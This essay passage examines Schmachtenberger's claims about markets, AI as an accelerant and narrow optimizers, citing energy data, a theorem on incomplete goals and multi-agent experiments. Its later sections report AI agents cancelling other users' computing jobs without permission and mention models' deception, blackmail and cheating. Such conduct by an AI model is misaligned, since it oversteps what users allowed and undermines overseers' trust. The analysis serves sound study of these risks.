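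The same distinction applies to energy. Every industry needs energy, but none needs it to come from coal, oil or gas if another source will work at an affordable cost. His reply is not decisive, because cutting emissions does not always mean using less energy. Where clean electricity can replace fossil fuel, climate change is more like the ozone problem than he allows, though it is far larger in scale and some uses, such as steelmaking and long-distance flight, are hard to convert.

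Some economies have grown while cutting their emissions, which economists call *absolute decoupling*. Between 1990 and 2023, the European Union's net greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 37 percent while its economy grew by about 68 percent. Those figures leave out emissions from making imported goods, which is the objection Hagens raises about the United States. In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, two researchers who favour less growth in rich countries, counted imports and still found that 11 of 36 high-income countries had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. They calculated that these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 percent at those rates.

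The world as a whole has not cut its emissions while its economy grew. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Hagens says that since 1990 the world has become 36 percent more energy-efficient but uses 63 percent more energy. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, his figures imply that output grew faster than energy use, to about 2.2 times its earlier level (1.36 × 1.63). The evidence shows that an economy can grow without emitting more, but not that emissions will fall fast enough. It also concerns only one kind of damage, since a country can cut its emissions while it loses topsoil and insects.

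### What a likeness can prove

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared markets with a runaway AI before Schmachtenberger did, in a BuzzFeed article that argued that the real danger to civilization is runaway capitalism. Chiang suggested that technology billionaires fear an AI that will stop at nothing because they run their own companies that way, and that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

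Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch had used the cancer image in 2014, replied in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that the likeness is real. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, politics favours whatever wins elections, markets favour whatever makes money, and a future AI might pursue its own goal with the same indifference to everything else people value. The staff of Facebook know perfectly well that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on it. (Schmachtenberger also uses Facebook as an example, and thinks that the same technology without advertising could have been built around people's psychological development.)

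Alexander denied that the likeness makes fears about AI foolish. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion plant because stars are the real ones. He also pointed out that Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the fear before Silicon Valley took an interest, so it did not start with billionaires.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. One of them, komponisto, said that Chiang was arguing about capitalism and had used the fear of AI only to show what is wrong with it. On that reading, Chiang and Schmachtenberger make similar arguments, and Alexander's objection applies to neither of them. It does apply to anyone who uses the likeness between markets and AI to settle a question about AI, in either direction. If markets are badly misaligned, that is some reason to worry about the goals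 companies will give their AI systems, but it cannot show how an AI would behave if it had goals of its own.

Fin Moorhouse, the host of Hear This Idea, asked Boeree why companies have not already ruined the world if they resemble dangerous AIs. She answered that they might have done more harm without regulation and liability, and that they are using up oil and rare materials at the expense of future generations. Moorhouse suggested another reason, that companies learn slowly from crude signals such as quarterly profits and become less efficient as they grow. The same page quotes a study of more than 23,000 listed companies in which profit per employee fell as the number of employees rose.

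Moorhouse had brought up cancer earlier and drawn a more hopeful lesson from it than Schmachtenberger does. He said that cells go rogue in everyone's body, but people mostly survive because they have immune systems, just as societies have police forces and social pressure against selfish behaviour. Boeree replied that these defences had always been good enough until technology began to improve exponentially.

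## AI as an accelerant and as a narrow optimizer

Boeree's worry about exponential technology applies most strongly to AI, because AI can help people improve almost every other technology. Schmachtenberger makes two claims about AI that need different evidence. He argues that people will use AI to pursue the goals they already have, which will bring on existing dangers sooner. He also argues that an autonomous AI with a narrow goal could destroy whatever that goal leaves out. When he discussed both claims with Hagens in May 2023, he classed an AI beyond human control as one of the risks in the metacrisis, but called AI in human hands "an accelerant to all of them".

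Hagens worried that AI would make the superorganism hungrier and might kill the host, but cancer came up only as a disease that AI might help to cure. In the 2022 tumour image, AI under human control would resemble the new blood vessels that feed a tumour, while an autonomous AI would be the tumour itself. The comparison between autonomous AI and a tumour is shaky because a tumour dies with its host, whereas an AI that ran its own power stations and factories could outlive the people who built it.

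The word "cancer" returned to Hagens's podcast in 2025 with another meaning. In the episode *Algorithmic Cancer*, the AI researcher Connor Leahy uses the title phrase for AI-generated content that crowds out human work, helped by algorithms that cannot tell the two apart. The comparison with biological cancer fits fairly well, since such content is easy to copy and takes attention that human work would otherwise get. But Leahy's phrase concerns songs, pictures and articles, and it is not a later version of Schmachtenberger's argument.

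### A tool that improves other tools

Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because he thinks "dual use", the military term for technology with both civilian and military applications, is too weak. Computation helps with drones, medicines, propaganda, financial trading, nuclear weapons and the chips that run more AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon does not make anyone better at designing drones or medicines. A system that predicts how proteins fold could help cure cancers or design a bioweapon. One that finds the weak points in a supply chain could help a company repair them or a terrorist attack them. Developing such a system for a good purpose also makes the harmful use easier for everyone else.

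He adds that people who want to kill large numbers of strangers have often lacked technical skill or the ability to organize others, and that "we have been saved by this". AI could supply some of that skill and organizing ability.

The argument goes too quickly from the claim that AI helps with everything to the claim that AI makes every danger worse, since AI also helps defenders. A program that finds software flaws helps both the attacker who exploits them and the company that repairs them. Which side gains more will vary, partly with how quickly defenders can distribute a fix. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine has to be made in factories and given in clinics.

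Schmachtenberger acknowledges AI's benefits, including better batteries, fusion power and lower-energy supply chains. He says that if his own daughter were dying of cancer, he would not want to hear about slowing down the research. But he expects the harms to outweigh the benefits because markets reward whoever worries least about risk. The accelerant claim therefore depends on that argument and has the same exceptions, such as medicines.

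### Efficiency and the Jevons paradox

AI might make factories and transport more energy-efficient, but Hagens doubts that this would reduce total energy use. His reason is the *Jevons paradox*, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. A better steam engine needs less coal for the same work, so the work becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it. If an engine needs half as much coal and people use it one and a half times as much, coal consumption falls by a quarter. If they use it three times as much, consumption rises by half, which is the paradox. This does not always happen, since people who buy an efficient refrigerator, for example, rarely buy more refrigerators as a result.

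Schmachtenberger uses mining as an example. Some deposits cost slightly more to extract than the ore would sell for, so companies leave them in the ground. If AI cuts the cost of mining, many of these deposits become profitable at once, and the more efficient industry digs up more ore.

AI's own electricity use offers a partial test. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for one AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres built mainly for AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that consumption by all data centres rose 17 percent that year, while world electricity demand rose 3 percent. Data centre consumption had grown 12 percent a year over the previous five years, according to the IEA's *Energy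 demand from AI*.

The agency projects that data centres' consumption will grow about 14 percent a year, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be around 3 percent of world demand. In November 2026 the agency was still warning of a possible doubling, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

These figures look like the Jevons paradox. If every task had needed only a tenth of the energy, 50 percent more electricity would have powered 15 times as many tasks. The big providers reported about three times as many active users, and people also moved to heavier work, such as making videos or running AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. Few people would pay for that work at the old level of efficiency. But the figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth.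 Five technology companies spent more than 400 billion dollars on capital projects in 2025, partly in the hope of future demand, and the models also became more useful.

Hagens said that he worries less about the power AI uses than about everything else it will speed up. The evidence for this larger effect is much weaker. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent, and that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3 percent of the energy used by consumers and industry if companies adopt them widely. Because the two effects are about the same size, it is unclear whether together they would raise or lower energy demand. The agency expects energy policy to matter far more than either.

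In the 2023 conversation, Hagens wondered why climate researchers were not discussing AI as something that could push carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was then about 420, so it would have to rise by 8 parts per million a year, roughly three times the recent average. The agency projects that data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, less than 1 percent of what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Such projections assume that AI raises productivity task by task, and they could be far too low if AI came to do most human work. They also do not cover soil, minerals or wildlife.

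### Whether more measures would help

An autonomous AI raises a different problem, because people may be unable to correct its goal later. Schmachtenberger thinks that adding everything people care about to the goal cannot make it safe. If the goal were to raise a score combining GDP, inequality and carbon emissions, a powerful AI could still do so by damaging things the score leaves out. He expects the same problem with a hundred measures. "The metric set that is definable is not the right metric set," he told Hagens, and he called optimization the wrong framework for thinking about everything that matters.

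In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a mathematical version of this problem. In their model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one feature means less of another. A person gives a robot a goal that counts only some of the features, and the robot pursues it as far as resources allow.

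They first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If such a feature were any higher, the robot could give up a little of it to get more of something the goal includes.

This is not always a disaster, since people can do without some things. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is. If, for every level of human welfare, the set of achievable states at least that good is *compact* (closed and bounded), then no gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one feature. Pursuing any incomplete goal then eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided that a neglected feature can fall far enough. Without the compactness condition, this outcome is no longer guaranteed.

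Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but tell the system to maximize only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops. The same happens whichever two they choose.

A simpler case shows how much the result depends on what the goal omits. An optimizer has 12 units of resources and four possible goods, and it divides the resources equally among the goods it counts. The table shows the value of the result, calculated in two ways. The sum of square roots suits goods that people can do without, such as theatres and parks, while the sum of natural logarithms suits essentials such as water and food, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

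| Goods counted | Units of each good | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | Minus infinity |
| Three | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 | Minus infinity |
| All four | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 | 4.39 |

Schmachtenberger's claim is wrong with square roots, because each added measure helps, but it is nearly right with logarithms. In that case, counting three goods is as ruinous as counting two, and only the complete list avoids disaster. He should therefore claim only that adding measures fails when the list still omits something that nothing else can replace.

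A limit can achieve almost as much as a complete list of goods. Suppose a law reserves 2 units for the fourth good, and the optimizer divides the other 10 equally among the three it counts. The sum of square roots is then 6.89 and the sum of logarithms 4.31, both close to the best possible. The lawmakers need to know that the fourth good matters, but not how to weigh it against the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest another remedy, which is to let the person keep changing the robot's goal as the world changes. The robot can then produce real gains even under pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour, but the person must notice the damage in time and remain in control. Industry had used CFCs for about 40 years before chemists realized in 1974 that they threatened the ozone layer, so Schmachtenberger's concern about unknown harms still applies. The danger may also be smaller than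 in the model, because the things people value do not always compete. A city that cuts air pollution to reduce deaths also gets clearer views, even if nobody measures visibility.

### Whether AI systems have a single goal

The theorem assumes a system that pushes one goal as far as it can. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the assumption that current models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the huge quantity of human writing they are first trained on. Later training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to find its own method, which could be to seize power.

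Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk. He notes that researchers have already seen AI models engage in behaviours such as deception, blackmail and cheating, and he expects some bad behaviour to become more coherent as models learn to complete longer tasks. He objects mainly to concluding from a simple theory that disaster is inevitable.

His company sells these models, and he relies largely on its research, but his objection to the idea of a literal paperclip maximizer is a good one. It does not affect the accelerant claim, because a model with mixed motives can still help a company to lobby or an army to choose targets. The objection may also hold only for a time, because developers will have a reason to build more single-minded systems if those win more customers or battles. Schmachtenberger's argument about AI companies starts from that competitive pressure. He told Hagens that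 an AI will serve the goals of the group that builds it, so he looks for narrowness in the group first.

Many AI systems now fall between the tools and the autonomous agents Schmachtenberger distinguished in 2023. They work for hours without supervision, but on a task a user gave them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. They ran five leading models through 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario they compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent, usually running each arrangement 20 times.

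The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could message each other. For the first two settings, it shows the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing one.

| Setting | Model | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
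| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Software queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3 | 70.5 |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication, and the shared agent met it about twice as often as the teams did. When agents could not send messages, the teams almost completely failed at these tasks and at the computing budget, where they reached only 7 percent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

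This resembles Schmachtenberger's multipolar trap, but the details fit less well. In his forest, every tribe takes what it can, whereas many of these agents did nothing. As computing teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. A tumour is a poor model for a group whose members wait for someone else to act. In the group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it often had not arrived by the time that agent paid.

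Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen did behave more like cheater cells. They cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while agents built on Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore harm its neighbours and still raise the group's score, which is another case where a single measure can hide harm.

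Simple rules often closed the gap. When the researchers told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5. Both did better than the shared agent, which had not received those instructions. In the bookings, when software stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73 percent of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers just reran them. But the researchers controlled the platform, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet in the outside world may have no leader or common rules.

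Dividing work among agents can also produce good results. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten agents shared a goal and their discoveries. On one task the team scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1. Teams also did better on most of the other tasks. Adding a manager made the results worse on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. The trouble in *Worse Together* came from competing requests combined with poor communication and unclear responsibility.

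### Wisdom, agreements and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger's general remedy is for wisdom to restrain intelligence. He uses "wisdom" to mean the capacity to choose and limit goals with the whole in mind, including whatever the available measures miss. He admits that wisdom is hard to define, but he regards law as one of its practical forms. His best example is the Sabbath. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead, and everyone else has to follow or lose influence. Banning work for one day removes that advantage and gives people time to consider which goals are worth having.

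Like the reserved units in the example above, the Sabbath sets a limit instead of weighing rest against income. Germany still closes most shops on Sundays for similar reasons, though online shops take German orders all week.

For AI, he wants an agreement to slow the race. He compares it to nuclear deterrence, under which each side holds back because winning a nuclear war would also mean losing it. The comparison shows why AI is harder. Almost everyone agrees that nuclear war would be ruinous, whereas many AI developers expect the winner of their race to cure diseases and make everyone rich. Good intentions do not take a company out of the race either. OpenAI began as a nonprofit concerned with safety and now competes for customers, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over similar concerns, does the same. (Schmachtenberger wrongly called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft,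 which was only its largest investor.)

He also asks how anyone would know that a rival was keeping its promise. Inspectors could find large AI data centres much more easily than a laboratory that alters viruses, because of their size and power use. The IEA already tracks the growth of these centres by satellite, and a single rack of servers may soon draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. But a satellite cannot show what the computers are doing, and if training becomes more efficient as quickly as everyday use has, a forbidden project could eventually fit in a much smaller building.

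An AI that tracked every externality and directed the economy accordingly might prevent many catastrophes, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and one failure or corrupt official could affect the whole world. Schmachtenberger therefore looks for a *third attractor*, a future that avoids both catastrophe and the centralized control that might prevent it. He imagines new institutions that keep checks on power and use AI to help people deliberate and coordinate, much as democracy came to depend on the printing press.

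Schmachtenberger says little about how to achieve the changes he calls for. Hagens asked whether small nonprofit groups could build AI in the service of all life, or whether armies and large companies would outcompete them. Schmachtenberger replied that "it doesn't look good", and hoped that enough people would recognize the danger and agree to slow down. Near the end, he said his closing thoughts on wisdom described what people need to bring about, "which is not saying how we enact it".

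His own theory makes this gap more serious. He says that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside competing companies and states, and that the builders must aim for all life to thrive in perpetuity, but also that groups with wide goals tend to lose to groups with narrow ones. Wise institutions would help to raise wise people, who would maintain the institutions, yet he does not explain how either could gain power first. More modest steps, such as making developers pay for the harm they cause or inspecting the largest data centres, would not require anyone to represent all life, but governments would still have to agree on something specific. He does not say which agreement should come first or why the leading countries would sign it.
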